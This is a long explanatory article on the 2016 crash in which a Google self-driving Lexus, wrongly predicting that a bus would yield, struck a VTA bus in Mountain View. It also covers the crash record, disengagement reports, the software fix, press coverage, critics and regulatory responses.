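# The 2016 collision between a Google self-driving car and a Mountain View bus

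## Google's road tests and the rules for them before the crash

The Google self-driving car project began in 2009 as a research programme to build cars that drive without human help. In December 2016 it became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. The project aimed to improve road safety "by removing the driver entirely", according to *Waymo*, a short history by X, the Alphabet laboratory that housed it. On 14 February 2016 one of the project's test cars, a converted Lexus, ran into the side of a public bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted for the first time that its software was partly responsible for a crash. Until then the company had maintained that its self-driving cars had never caused one. Considerable evidence supported that claim, though less than the usual figures suggest. The claim mattered because Google was then asking regulators to allow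 cars with no steering wheel.

### The cars and their test drivers

At the end of January 2016, Google had 22 Lexus RX 450h sport utility vehicles and 33 small prototypes driving themselves on public streets, with 41 of the cars in Mountain View, near its headquarters, and 14 in Austin, Texas (Google, 2016). Edmunds reported that Google picked the Lexus because its sloping rear hatch gives the roof sensors a good view in all directions. The cars sensed the road with radar, lasers and cameras, and onboard computers drove them.

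*How Autonomous Vehicles Think*, a later page from Let's Talk Autonomous Driving about Waymo's system, divides driving into four questions: where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next, and what the car should do. These questions fit the 2016 cars reasonably well. The cars depended on a map to locate themselves. Before the software drove in a new area, Google employees drove there manually and recorded lane lines, curb heights and the height of the traffic signals. The software could then compare sensor data with the map. In Austin, the mapping crews also collected examples of traffic lights, most of which are horizontal and dimmer than those in Mountain View.

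The software had to estimate what other people were about to do, which neither the map nor the sensors could show, and then choose a path that fitted the estimate. Google (2015) described a night drive in which a cyclist riding against the traffic suddenly turned left, straight at the car. The software projected the cyclist's path and the car stopped. Merging is harder, since the right move depends on whether somebody else makes room. Google's engineers simulated thousands of variations of a three-car merge, varying the cars' speeds and when they nudged in, and checked that the software drove as intended each time. Before putting any software change into the fleet, they could also replay the project's whole driving history with the new version.

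California required a person in the driver's seat of every test car. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the test permits, introduced its testing rules in September 2014. The test driver had to be an employee, contractor or designee of the manufacturer, according to the text printed by Autoblog (2014). Government Technology reported that the driver also had to be capable of taking over immediately. Google's test drivers took a four-week, full-time course, according to 9to5Google's *It takes four weeks to learn how not to drive*. On the road, the test driver took hands and feet off the controls and pressed a "Go" button to start autonomous mode, in which the software steered, braked and accelerated while the driver watched. Google also banned texting, eating and smoking, according to Gizmodo.

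### The crash record

By January 2016, the project's record was usually given as 17 crashes, none of them Google's fault, in over 1.3 million autonomous miles. 9to5Google's *Google self-driving cars would have caused 10 accidents in 2015* and Fortune (2016) both reported roughly this. But the figures do not match, because the mileage covers only what the software had driven since 2009, while the crashes include some that happened while a person was driving. Fortune dated the mileage from September 2014, which cannot be right, because Google's cars drove only 424,331 autonomous miles on California's public roads between then and November 2015.

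Google's report for May 2015 described every accident since the start of the project, 12 in 1.8 million miles of autonomous and manual driving combined. Eight of the 12 happened before September 2014. *In California tests, self-driving cars still need human help*, an Associated Press article (Pritchard, 2016), reports nine collisions from September 2014 to January 2016, which brings the total since the start of the project to 17.

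Of the 12 collisions Google described, five happened in manual mode and six in autonomous mode. In the other, in February 2015, the test driver took over just before a car that had rolled through a stop sign hit the Lexus. In eight of the 12, another vehicle ran into the back of Google's car, usually while Google's car was stopped. Google was clearly at fault in one collision, in August 2011, when an employee on an errand, driving a company Prius manually, ran into the back of a stopped car. Fortune's statement that Google was "never at fault" therefore goes too far. Google claimed only that the self-driving car was never the cause, and nothing in its list contradicts that. Google wrote the list itself, but Pritchard reported that Virginia Tech researchers found the other car responsible in each of the nine collisions since September 2014.

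The other totals in the press cover parts of the same list. The Los Angeles Times' *Google acknowledges 11 accidents with its self-driving cars* (2015) reported 11 for the whole project, before the twelfth happened, and three since September 2014, when companies first had to report every collision to the DMV. Some news stories reported nearly a dozen collisions around Mountain View since spring 2014. This roughly matches the list and Pritchard's count, which together give ten from July 2014 on, or eleven including one on the highway near Belmont in March 2014.

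DW's *Google's self-drive crash rate* put Google's 11 accidents in 1.7 million miles at about 0.6 per 100,000 miles, twice the national rate of about 0.3 for reported crashes with property damage only. The comparison puts Google at a disadvantage because it listed even the brush of a mirror against a sensor, while ordinary drivers leave many such incidents unreported. Google wrote that as many as 55 percent of minor accidents go unreported. If 55 percent do, the true national rate would be nearer 0.67, about the same as Google's. There were too few crashes to show whether Google's cars crashed more or less often than other people's.

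### What the test drivers prevented

Another reason for caution about the record was that a test driver was always in the car and could prevent crashes. Google gave some idea of how often this happened on 12 January 2016, when it published its first annual report on disengagements, the moments in testing when control passes from the software to the test driver. California required such a report from every company with a testing permit. Google had lobbied against the requirement, saying that people could misinterpret the data.

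Google reported 341 disengagements in its 424,331 miles, or about one every 1,240 miles. The software or sensors failed in 272 of them, and the test driver chose to take over for safety in the other 69. Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit group and frequent critic of Google, highlighted 119 cases of "perception discrepancy", in which the sensors did not correctly perceive an object such as an overhanging branch. It also pointed to 55 cases of an unwanted manoeuvre, such as coming too close to a parked car, and three caused by road construction. Google's overall rate was good by the standards of the time. Nissan reported 106 takeovers in 1,485 miles, or one every 14 miles.

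Google also ran the takeovers through its simulator to see what would have happened if the test driver had done nothing. Press reports again gave different totals. Pritchard reported 11 crashes, eight of which would have been the Google car's fault, and two other cases in which the car would have hit a traffic cone. 9to5Google reported ten accidents that Google's cars would have caused. The two reports agree if the cones are counted, since Google's car would then have been responsible for ten of 13 contacts.

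Ten contacts in 424,331 miles is about one every 42,000 miles. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who follows the field, called the rate of potential collisions "not terribly high, but certainly not trivial". The exact number deserves little weight because it came from Google's own model, which had to assume how other road users would have behaved. Still, by Google's own estimate, the software would have caused several crashes during those months without a test driver, though it caused none on the road. Chris Urmson, who led the project, told Pritchard, "It's not quite ready yet," and said this was why Google tested its cars with a steering wheel and pedals.

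### Cars without steering wheels

Google ultimately wanted to offer the public a car with no steering wheel or pedals. It argued that human error is the biggest danger in driving, so letting a passenger take the wheel makes the car less safe, because he may override a correct decision by the software.

A 2012 state law required the California DMV to write rules for self-driving cars, first for testing and then for public use. The department published a draft of the rules for public use on 16 December 2015. According to its *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015), every car would need a licensed driver with a special certificate, who would monitor it at all times, be ready to take over and be responsible for any traffic violations. The draft excluded cars that can run with nobody in the driver's seat because, the department said, manufacturers needed more experience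 testing them. The Associated Press reported in *Eye on safety, California sets rules for self-driving cars* (Pritchard, 2015) that the draft also required a steering wheel and a safety check by an independent certifier. Google and the traditional carmakers wanted to certify their own cars.

Google said it was "gravely disappointed" with the draft rules. *Regulators get input—sort of—on self-driving car rollout* (Pritchard, 2016) describes a public workshop in Sacramento on 28 January, where Urmson warned the DMV against assuming that a person behind the wheel makes driving safer. He said Google's car would not be available in California if the draft stood. Several blind people asked the department not to block a technology that could change their lives. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog said the department had got the draft "exactly right".

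Simpson had already said that the disengagement report proved the need for a driver. Urmson agreed that the cars of 2016 needed one, but the two differed over whether a rule for later cars should assume a driver. The January figures are weak evidence either way, because they came from employees who had weeks of training, whose job was to watch the road, and who typically had control within a second of the software's signal. The draft would have put a customer in that seat. The DMV later moved partway towards Google's position. Fortune (2016) reported in October 2016 that a revised proposal allowed for advanced cars with no human driver and no steering wheel. The final rules let the department issue permits for driverless cars from 2 April 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*.

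Google had meanwhile raised the matter with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Many of those standards refer to a driver, who must, for instance, be able to reach the controls and see behind the car. Federal regulations define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in a car without a steering wheel fits that description. On 12 November 2015 Google asked how the standards would apply to such a car and proposed, among other readings, that "driver" could mean the software.

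NHTSA (2016) accepted that reading in a letter of 4 February. Its chief counsel reasoned that if no one on board can drive, the "driver" is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". The letter became public the following week, a few days before the collision, and Fortune (2016) called it a major step toward winning approval for autonomous vehicles.

Calling the software the driver did not make Google's planned car legal, because the car still had to meet each standard as written. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. NHTSA observed that the software has neither feet nor hands, and concluded that it could not remove the requirement through interpretation. It would have to amend the standard or grant Google an exemption. NHTSA agreed that the view behind the car could go to the software, but it had no test for whether the software received enough information,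 and it would not treat the car as compliant without one. NHTSA confirmed that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel, but the standard on lights requires that a turn signal can be cancelled by hand.

NHTSA also confined its answer to the design that Google had described and kept the right to change or revoke it. Such letters are guidance without the force of law, according to NHTSA's *Interpretation File Search*. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) reported that Anthony Foxx, then Secretary of Transportation, called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove that their cars met the standards. NHTSA (2020) later wrote that the letter had "imposed major design restrictions" because it effectively required manufacturers to design their cars so that the agency could carry out every element of every test procedure.

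None of this applied to the Lexus fleet. Those cars had steering wheels and brake pedals, and a test driver sat behind the wheel, so by the ordinary federal definition that person was the driver, even in autonomous mode. Google had asked NHTSA how to certify a car that it had not yet put on sale, and the agency's answer did not address liability, meaning who would legally have to pay if one of Google's cars hit something.

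## 14 February 2016: the collision, the wrong prediction and the software change

Google supplied most of the evidence about the crash, in its accident report to the DMV and its monthly report for February, available as Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016). The main independent record is footage from cameras on the bus, which can show where the vehicles went but not what the software expected.

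### Two lines of traffic in one lane

El Camino Real, where the crash happened, is a boulevard with three lanes in each direction. Some of its right-hand lanes are wide enough for two lines of traffic. Drivers turning right there often have to wait for pedestrians, so they usually pull over to the curb to let cars going straight pass on their left. Several weeks before the crash, Google began programming its cars to do the same.

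Moving to the curb was more considerate of other drivers, but it made the software's task harder. Traffic that would have stayed behind a car in the middle of the lane could now come alongside, and if something blocked the curb, the car had to find a way back in. Google's practice of replaying old drives with new software may have helped little, because the old recordings probably held few cases of a Google car trying to rejoin the line of traffic from the curb.

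Crowe (2016), in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident*, quoted the accident report at length. The Lexus was heading east in autonomous mode in the far right lane, towards a red light at Castro Street. It signalled a right turn and moved to the right side of the lane to pass cars waiting to go straight on. It stopped when sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. Pritchard (2016), in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus*, described two small black bags on either side of the drain.

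When the light turned green, the line on the left began to move and a few cars passed the Lexus. The Lexus then started to angle back towards the middle of the lane to get around the sandbags. The test driver saw a bus coming up from behind in the left mirror and believed it would stop or slow down. About three seconds later, the left front of the Lexus hit the right side of the bus. The Lexus was moving at less than 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph.

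The Lexus and the bus were in the same lane throughout, which many accounts got wrong. Engadget's *Google self-driving car crashes into a bus* (2016) said the car moved into the "center lane", Fortune (2016) said it pulled into another lane, and Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus* said it left its lane to prepare for the turn. The mistake matters because a driver who crosses a painted line to change lanes normally has to wait for the traffic on the other side, and no line separated the Lexus from the bus. Brad Templeton argued in his blog post *Google's crash is a very positive sign* (2016) that traffic law does not envisage a merge inside a single lane and does not oblige anyone to slow down and let a car in. People manage such merges by custom, so the software had to estimate what this bus driver would do.

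### The damage

The bus belonged to the Santa Clara Valley Transportation Authority (VTA), the local public transport agency. It was an articulated bus, with two sections joined by a flexible pivot, and was carrying a driver and 15 passengers on route 22. These details come from a San Francisco Chronicle story, available as Consumer Watchdog's *Google Self-Driving Car In Fender-Bender With VTA Bus*, which put the crash at about 3:20 p.m. The Chronicle also wrote that the bus struck the car, but Google reported, and the cameras recorded, that the car struck the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the passengers moved to another bus.

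The Lexus was more badly damaged than the bus. According to Pritchard, the impact crumpled its left front side, flattened the tyre and tore off a radar unit, and a truck had to tow it away. VTA put the damage to the bus at $2,000 to $3,000. Google would not disclose its own repair costs. Business Insider wrote that the bus dragged the car across the intersection, but in the footage Pritchard saw the Lexus bounce off the side of the bus. *Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus* (Crowe, 2016) quotes a motorist a few cars behind who did not realise there had been a collision until the Lexus pulled over past the intersection.

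Sources differ on where the car hit the bus. VTA's spokeswoman said it struck the "pivoting joint" in the middle, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus* (2016). In a news story available from Consumer Watchdog as *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Public Bus Near Mountain View Headquarters*, she also mentioned a bent piece of metal there. The photographs that Pritchard described show the radar unit wedged between two passenger doors, scrapes in front of and behind the doorway, and a long scratch along the side. These accounts can both be true, because the bus was moving much faster than the car and the point of contact would have slid backwards along the bus, perhaps from the doors to the pivot.

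### Why the software expected the bus to yield

"We saw the bus, we tracked the bus," Urmson told Pritchard (2016) in an interview reported in *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*, but he said Google had expected the bus to slow down. The failure was therefore in the yield prediction, the software's estimate of whether another road user will slow down or stop to let the car in.

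Urmson had told an audience at a federal transport research centre that if a car drives based on where everybody is right now, "you're going to have a bad day", according to the Volpe Center's *Realizing Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016). Guarino reported in *Google Self-Driving Car's Chris Urmson* that the cars could sense objects up to 200 metres away and made a prediction ten times a second. At that rate, the software made about 30 predictions in the three seconds before the contact.

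Google gave two reasons for the wrong prediction. In the February report, it wrote that the software expected the bus to yield because the car was ahead of it. Urmson gave the other reason in March at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology and arts conference in Austin. CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus* reported that the software had estimated that the bus did not have enough room to get past and so assumed it would stop, while the bus driver had made a different assumption about the car.

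The software treated the gap as too narrow for the bus, and it was only slightly wrong. In the talk that Guarino covered, Urmson said Google had returned to the scene and found that the bus would have passed a stationary Lexus with less than a foot to spare. He attributed the error to underestimating the bus driver, who thought there was plenty of room, according to Business Insider's account of the same talk. Someone who drives a wide vehicle for a living may be used to tight gaps.

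The bus driver may also have misread the car. Google supposed he expected it to stay put, and Templeton suggested he thought it was stuck behind the sandbags. These are guesses, but they fit the footage. Pritchard describes the driver opening his mouth in surprise and then gesturing as if to ask why the car had hit his bus.

The footage also makes the software's choice look worse than Google's description does. KQED noted that a forward-facing camera on the bus showed a GMC Yukon SUV little more than one car length ahead. Pritchard was surprised that software Google described as conservative had tried to slip in front of the bus. The Lexus could not have fitted into that space at its own speed unless the bus braked, so the manoeuvre depended on the prediction that the bus would yield.

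At a steady 15 mph, a bus travels 22 feet per second, or about 66 feet in the three seconds that Google reported. A car at 2 mph travels less than 9 feet in the same time. The actual distances may have been different, since Google gave the speeds only at the moment of contact. But at a steady 15 mph, the bus would have covered a third of the 66 feet while an observer spent one second checking whether it was slowing.

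The test driver did not try to intervene. Google wrote that the driver had been watching the bus in the mirror and expected that it would slow or stop and that there would be enough space to merge. This account comes only from Google, but if it is accurate, inattention was not the problem. It also suggests that a trained person could make the same wrong prediction as the software. Test drivers can correct the software only after noticing that it is wrong, so they are not a safeguard against mistakes they also make.

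### How sure should the car have been?

Google never published the algorithm that made the decision or the probability it gave to the bus yielding. *Predicting trajectories of objects based on contextual information* (Fairfield, Ferguson and colleagues, 2016), a patent Google received twelve days before the crash, describes a general procedure that such a system can use. The computer identifies an object's position and heading, then uses a map to list what the object could do next. It works out the possible paths and uses contextual information to give each one a likelihood. The patent does not establish that the Lexus used this procedure.

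MIT's *Anticipating others' behavior on the road* describes a later method, M2I, which takes two road users whose paths may conflict and classifies one as the passer and the other as the yielder. It predicts the passer's path independently, then predicts how the yielder will respond. In those terms, Google's software treated the bus as the yielder when it was the passer. Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, has also published research on prediction, including *VectorNet* in 2020, four years after the crash.

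A prediction alone does not decide whether to go. The software also needs some rule for how sure it must be, and a simple invented rule illustrates the problem. Let *p* be the chance that the other vehicle yields, *W* the cost of waiting and *C* the cost of a crash. Suppose that pulling out costs nothing if the other vehicle yields and always ends in a crash if it does not. The expected cost of pulling out is then (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the car should go only if this is less than *W*. Rearranged, the rule is:

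*p* > 1 − (*W* ÷ *C*)

If a crash is 100 times as bad as waiting, the self-driving car should pull out only when the other vehicle is more than 99% likely to yield. It should pull out in front of a car rated 99.5% likely to yield, because the expected harm is half that of waiting. It should wait for a bus rated 90% likely to yield, because the expected harm of pulling out is ten times that of waiting. These numbers are made up, but they show why "the bus will probably let us in" is a poor reason to move. A modest error can also cause a crash, because the self-driving car would pull out if its software wrongly rated the bus 99.5% likely to yield.

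The crash alone does not prove that the software's estimate was wrong, because a maneuver with a 99.5% chance of success would still fail about once in 200 attempts. But the small gap ahead of the bus and Urmson's own explanation both suggest that the estimate was wrong.

### The software change

Google replayed the incident and thousands of variations on it in its simulator, then changed the software. It wrote that its cars would now expect a bus or other large vehicle to give way less often than the rest of the traffic. In the invented example, this would mean lowering the bus's rating from 99.5% to 90% without changing the threshold. The car would then wait for the bus but could still pull out in front of an ordinary car.

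Urmson told a Senate committee on 15 March that Google's general procedure was to replay each incident with hundreds of variations, such as different speeds and positions for the other vehicles, and send what it learned to the whole fleet (Urmson, 2016, *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*). Such tests can show whether the software makes a better choice when a simulated bus keeps going, but finding out how often real bus drivers keep going requires observation on the road.

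At SXSW, Urmson also said that his team had "implemented 3,500 new tests" to prevent a repeat, according to *Google's Chris Urmson explains self-driving car crash* (2016). Korosec's *Google at SXSW* (2016), in Fortune, instead reported about 3,500 hours of tests. The figure is more likely to be the number of tests. Motor Authority also reported 3,500 tests, though as something Google still planned to do. The Daily Mail's *Google admits its self driving car got it wrong* (2016), which drew on CNET's coverage, gave the number of tests too. Neither figure is very informative without details of what each test involved.

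The change, as Google described it, would probably have prevented this crash, but it may not have corrected the whole error. The software had misjudged how narrow a gap a driver would attempt, and the driver of a small van may be just as willing to squeeze through. Gizmodo's *What Google's Self-Driving Car Team Learned From Hitting That Bus* reports an example from Urmson that did not depend on a large vehicle, in which a Google car on a freeway tried to get out of another car's blind spot, slowed too much and ended up moving into it. Google may have covered such cases in its new tests, but the only specific change it announced was for large vehicles.

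### Could the car have stopped?

Templeton raised a different objection. The car had hit the side of the bus, so he could not see why it had not abandoned the merge once the bus was clearly not yielding. He thought faster reactions and a better reading of the bus driver's intentions would probably have solved the problem.

Urmson gave a partial answer in his interview with Pritchard. He believed that the Lexus was already moving before the bus began to pass, and said there was "some momentum involved". Momentum cannot explain much here, because a car travelling at 2 mph stops within about six inches even with moderate braking. A half-second delay before braking would add about a foot and a half.

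The car's position was a more serious difficulty. A Lexus stopped at the curb would have had less than a foot of clearance, so once it had moved a foot to the left it was in the path of the bus, and stopping there would not have helped. The software had to revise its prediction early. But the front of the bus evidently passed without touching the car, so the car was still clear of the bus at that moment and kept moving. If the first contact was near the pivot, roughly the middle of a bus about 60 feet long, the front had passed more than a second earlier. That would have given the software time to make ten or more new predictions and stop the car. Google did not explain why the software kept the car moving.

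If the car could stop safely after starting to pull out, it could tolerate more wrong predictions about other drivers. Suppose, in the invented example, that it can still avoid a crash 95% of the time when the other vehicle fails to yield. The expected loss from pulling out in front of the bus then falls from ten times the loss from waiting to half of it, so the merge becomes acceptable even if the bus has only a 90% chance of yielding. The change Google announced improved the car's predictions, but it is unclear whether the car also became better at abandoning a merge.

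Templeton argued that robot cars cannot function in traffic if they always yield, and he did not conclude from the crash that the car should have been more timid in general. He expected some people to make too much of the crash. City driving depends on other people slowing down to let a car in, and a car that merges only when others are certain to yield may sit behind the sandbags until the road is empty. He said mistakes about who goes first seldom injure anyone, as long as no pedestrians or others smaller than a car are involved, and he considered a few dents acceptable while robot cars learned to merge.

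This is a good argument for attempting merges in general, but a weaker defence of this one, because the Lexus could have waited for the bus without yielding to everyone. At 15 mph, a 60-foot bus takes less than three seconds to go by. The Lexus had already let several cars pass, and letting the bus pass too would have delayed it very little unless a long line of traffic was following.

Waymo's cars later became more assertive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described one in San Francisco that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. This fits Templeton's view that a robot car must sometimes move into traffic without waiting for another driver to let it in. The same article reported that police in nearby San Bruno had pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, so the cars'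 assertiveness was not limited to merges where custom doesn't settle who goes first.

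## Admission and reaction: Google, its critics and the regulators

Google reported the crash to the DMV on 23 February, nine days after it happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* (2016). The crash became public on Monday 29 February, when the DMV posted the accident report on its website and Google released a statement.

### What Google admitted

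Google did not address fault in the accident report, as Pritchard noted the day it appeared, and wrote little about the software. In the key passage, which appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley*, Google wrote that the test driver believed the bus would stop or slow, but did not mention that the software had expected the same. Anyone who read only that passage could have attributed the crash to human misjudgement. Google described the software's prediction in its monthly report for February, which shares much of its wording with the statement.

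Google said "we clearly bear some responsibility", on the ground that the crash would not have happened if the Lexus had stayed where it was. This is an odd reason, because the same is true of the bus, and that alone does not make the bus driver responsible. A driver is at fault for a crash if his driving error caused it, and Google's reason shows only that its car was a cause. Google described the car's error earlier in Waymo's copy of the monthly report, writing that the car had predicted the bus would yield, but did not call it an error. Google conceded more by changing its software, since it would hardly have changed what its cars expect of buses if it had thought the expectation sound.

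Google also played down the crash. It called the collision "a classic example of the negotiation that's a normal part of driving" and wrote that human drivers misunderstand each other like this every day. Right after accepting some responsibility, it added that its test driver had made the same prediction as the car. Urmson told Pritchard that responsibility was "not black and white".

All this may be true, and it bears on how bad the mistake was, but it was an awkward defence for Google, which wanted to remove the steering wheel because people make too many mistakes. Showing that a person could easily have had the same crash helps to excuse a human driver, but it left open whether Google's software would have such crashes less often than people do.

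### The bus agency's finding and the "first" crash

VTA had not finished its own investigation when the story broke. By 9 March, its spokeswoman told Pritchard, it had concluded from the footage from eight cameras on the bus that its driver was not responsible, though a claims adjuster had yet to decide on liability. VTA released the footage because the Associated Press had filed a public records request.

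VTA's finding that the bus driver bore no responsibility is not independent, because VTA was judging its own employee. It is still plausible, since the bus was going straight at a modest speed and Google never accused the driver of doing anything wrong. But the finding fits poorly with Google's phrase "some responsibility", which implies that someone else bore the rest. If the bus driver bore none, it is hard to see who else could have, except Google's own test driver.

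Most of the press treated the crash as a first, but reports differed on what kind. Morris (2016), in *Google's Self-Driving Car Hit A City Bus*, wrote that a "supposedly flawless driving record" could be at risk. Recode reported in its headline that a Google car had hit another vehicle for the first time, which is true only of autonomous mode, since an employee driving manually had run into a stopped car in 2011. DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016) called the Lexus the first self-driving Google car in any fender-bender on a Mountain View street, although there had already been nearly a dozen in the area. Joseph (2016), writing for the nonprofit news organisation FairWarning, called it the first time any autonomous car had contributed to an accident on a public road, a claim about every company's cars that Google's records could not establish.

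Pritchard came closest when he wrote that this was the first crash in which Google acknowledged that its car had made a mistake, though the statement did not use the word "mistake". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 71* collects many of these headlines, but it also includes several later, unrelated crashes, one of them involving an Apple test car.

Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had commented on Google's January figures, told the Mercury News that he was "no more or less optimistic" after the crash. He said a crash was going to happen eventually, and he still thought nobody had shown that the technology was ready for a wide range of conditions. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reprinted his comments.

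In a news story available as Consumer Watchdog's *Google Asks Senate Committee For Fast-Tracked Rules On Self-Driving Cars*, the DMV's spokeswoman, Jessica Gonzalez, said the crash was the first to make people realise that the technology might not be ready. Until then, she said, Consumer Watchdog had been almost alone in telling the department that it opposed fully autonomous cars. Her remark is only an impression, but it is compatible with Smith's view. He already thought the technology unproven, so he learned nothing new from one minor crash, while people who had heard only that Google's cars never caused crashes had more to learn from it.

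### The critics' case

Consumer Watchdog's best argument was that Google's "one-paragraph account" was not good enough to inform new rules, as John Simpson complained in the group's 29 February release, *Google Robot Car Sideswipes Bus On Valentines Day*. The group wanted the police to investigate every crash of a self-driving car and all video and technical data to be made public. It had already petitioned the DMV for both in September 2015, and the bus crash gave it a good example to support its demands.

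California already required Google to keep its data from the moments before and after a collision. Robert Peterson, an insurance law expert at Santa Clara University, told Pritchard that there should therefore be no "he-said she-said" about the crash. "It's all there," he said. But the rule did not require Google to release the data, and the public could not see it. On 9 March, after VTA's footage came out, Consumer Watchdog (2016) demanded Google's own video and accused the company of using public roads "as their private laboratory". In late April, Consumer Watchdog said Google had no plans to release its video or data.

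The critics were right about this. The public saw footage of the crash only because the other vehicle carried cameras and belonged to a public agency. If the Lexus had scraped a private van, Google's account might have been the only one. The footage cannot explain why the Lexus kept moving after the front of the bus had passed, but Google's records might. A police investigation would have helped less, because the bus cameras already showed how the vehicles moved, and officers would have needed the same records to find out what the software was doing.

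On 3 March, the Center for Auto Safety, Consumers Union, Consumers for Auto Reliability and Safety, and Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA under President Carter, joined Consumer Watchdog in a letter to Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx and NHTSA's administrator, Mark Rosekind. Consumer Watchdog's *After Google Car Crashes Into Bus, Consumer Groups Call For Transparency* quotes their complaint that the two agencies had not held "a single public proceeding focused on autonomous vehicles". The groups asked for a public docket containing all documents and comments on the subject, including any company's request for an exemption from safety rules. They also asked for a public meeting well before NHTSA issued its model policy for the states, and a separate meeting between the groups and officials.

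The following week Rosekind announced two public meetings for April, as Consumer Watchdog reported. Given the timing, the letter may have helped prompt them, though NHTSA could already have been planning the meetings.

The groups also cited Google's disengagements to argue that the cars could not yet manage routine traffic without a person. Consumer Watchdog wanted every car to have a licensed driver, a steering wheel and a brake. Simpson took a steering wheel to the April meeting at Stanford University and gave it to Google's executives.

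The bus crash only weakly supports that demand, because the Lexus hit the bus even though it had a trained driver, a steering wheel and a brake. Simpson told Pritchard that a licensed driver was still necessary, but conceded that the one in the Lexus should have intervened and had not.

Google argued generally against relying on people to take over. In his written testimony to the Senate, Urmson cited research by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which people in partly self-driving cars took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. Joseph reported that one of Google's test drivers had turned round to look for a laptop on the back seat while travelling at 65 mph.

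But those are failures of attention, and Google said the test driver in Mountain View was watching the bus, so the crash doesn't support Google's argument either. A test driver may still catch the car's errors when he doesn't make the same ones himself, and Google's simulations suggested that its test drivers had prevented several crashes. One failure doesn't justify removing the driver, but it casts doubt on the idea, sometimes implied by Consumer Watchdog, that his presence is enough to ensure safety.

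### Foxx's comparison with human drivers

Foxx responded for the administration at the South by Southwest festival in March. According to the BBC's *Google car crash 'not a surprise'*, he said that any technology on the road would crash at some point. He argued that the technology should be compared with "what we have now on the roads", meaning human drivers, rather than with perfection. He asked people to consider how many crashes human behaviour had caused on the same day.

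Foxx was right to judge self-driving cars against human drivers. A self-driving car that sometimes crashes may still be worth having if people crash more often, and a rule that no self-driving car may ever cause a crash would keep out cars that save lives. But comparing the number of crashes that day was a bad example, because people caused far more crashes than Google's cars by driving vastly more miles. The comparison has to be between crashes per mile, and in 2016 Google's cars had not driven enough miles to give a reliable rate.

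Missy Cummings, who directed Duke University's robotics programme, made this point to the Senate that month. In *Hands Off*, Cummings (2016) noted that New York's taxis cover two million miles in a day and a half. She also cited a RAND Corporation estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to verify that they were as safe as human drivers. Google's cars had driven 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode, about half of one per cent of that. Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so comparing them would take fewer miles, but Google's list was too short even for that comparison.

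Urmson partly accepted this. He said at the Stanford meeting that Google's cars had done as well as human drivers or better in a preliminary analysis, but that the argument needed better data, according to Joseph. He also objected that disengagement reports record only what goes wrong and don't compare the cars with human drivers. He worried more that the technology would come too late to save lives.

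Foxx's standard, if anything, strengthens the demand for crash data, because nobody outside the companies can compare their cars with human drivers without knowing how often the cars crash and why. Cummings wanted companies to disclose how they tested their cars and publish the data for experts to check, before anyone certified the cars as safe.

### The DMV and NHTSA inquiries

The BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus* (2016) reported that Google would meet the DMV to discuss the crash and determine who was to blame. In early March the DMV said it was reviewing the crash. According to Fortune's *Auto Safety Regulators Want to Know More About Google's Car Crash* (2016), it said it could suspend or revoke a company's testing permit for conduct that made testing "an unreasonable risk to the public". A scrape at under 2 mph that injured nobody would have been a weak basis for such a finding,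 especially as Google had already changed the software.

Rosekind told Reuters on 10 March that NHTSA was collecting more information to get a "more detailed exploration of what exactly happened". He had spoken to Google the day before and found the company "very forthcoming". He said that understanding the crash was important for the guidance NHTSA was writing on self-driving cars. He suggested that one lesson was about how to make sure, after an incident, that the company corrects the problem and somebody checks that the correction works. This was a sensible concern in the case of the bus crash, since Google had announced a correction and nobody outside the company could tell how well it worked.

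The critics had reasons to doubt that NHTSA would press Google hard. About a month after the crash, Rosekind told a conference that his agency's goal was "to hasten this revolution", and the administration wanted to spend $3.9 billion over ten years on driverless cars. Joseph also found several former NHTSA officials working for the industry, including Ron Medford, once the agency's deputy administrator and by then Google's director of safety for the project. This helps to explain why the critics wanted the evidence made public, not just shown to NHTSA, although it does not show that the agency treated the bus crash leniently.

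There is no record of a suspension, fine or other sanction against Google over the crash. In mid-March Urmson told the Senate that the fleet was still in testing, with a test driver aboard every car. The cars were still on Mountain View's streets in September, when a driver ran a red light and hit one of the Lexuses (Morris, 2016, *Google Self-Driving Car in Serious Crash in Mountain View*, Fortune).

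### The Senate hearing

On 15 March, a month after the crash, Urmson appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee with Cummings and witnesses from General Motors, the parts maker Delphi and the ride-hailing company Lyft. Neither Urmson nor Cummings mentioned the crash in their written testimony, and neither do three reports of the hearing: Lowy's *Self-driving cars are 'absolutely not' ready for deployment* (2016), Government Technology's *Cybersecurity, Privacy and Safety Among Self-Driving Car Concerns Raised During Senate Hearing* and AutoInc.'s *Hearing Examines Future Vehicle Technologies*. The printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hands off* (2016), is 87 pages long, so a senator may have raised the crash without any of the three reports mentioning it.

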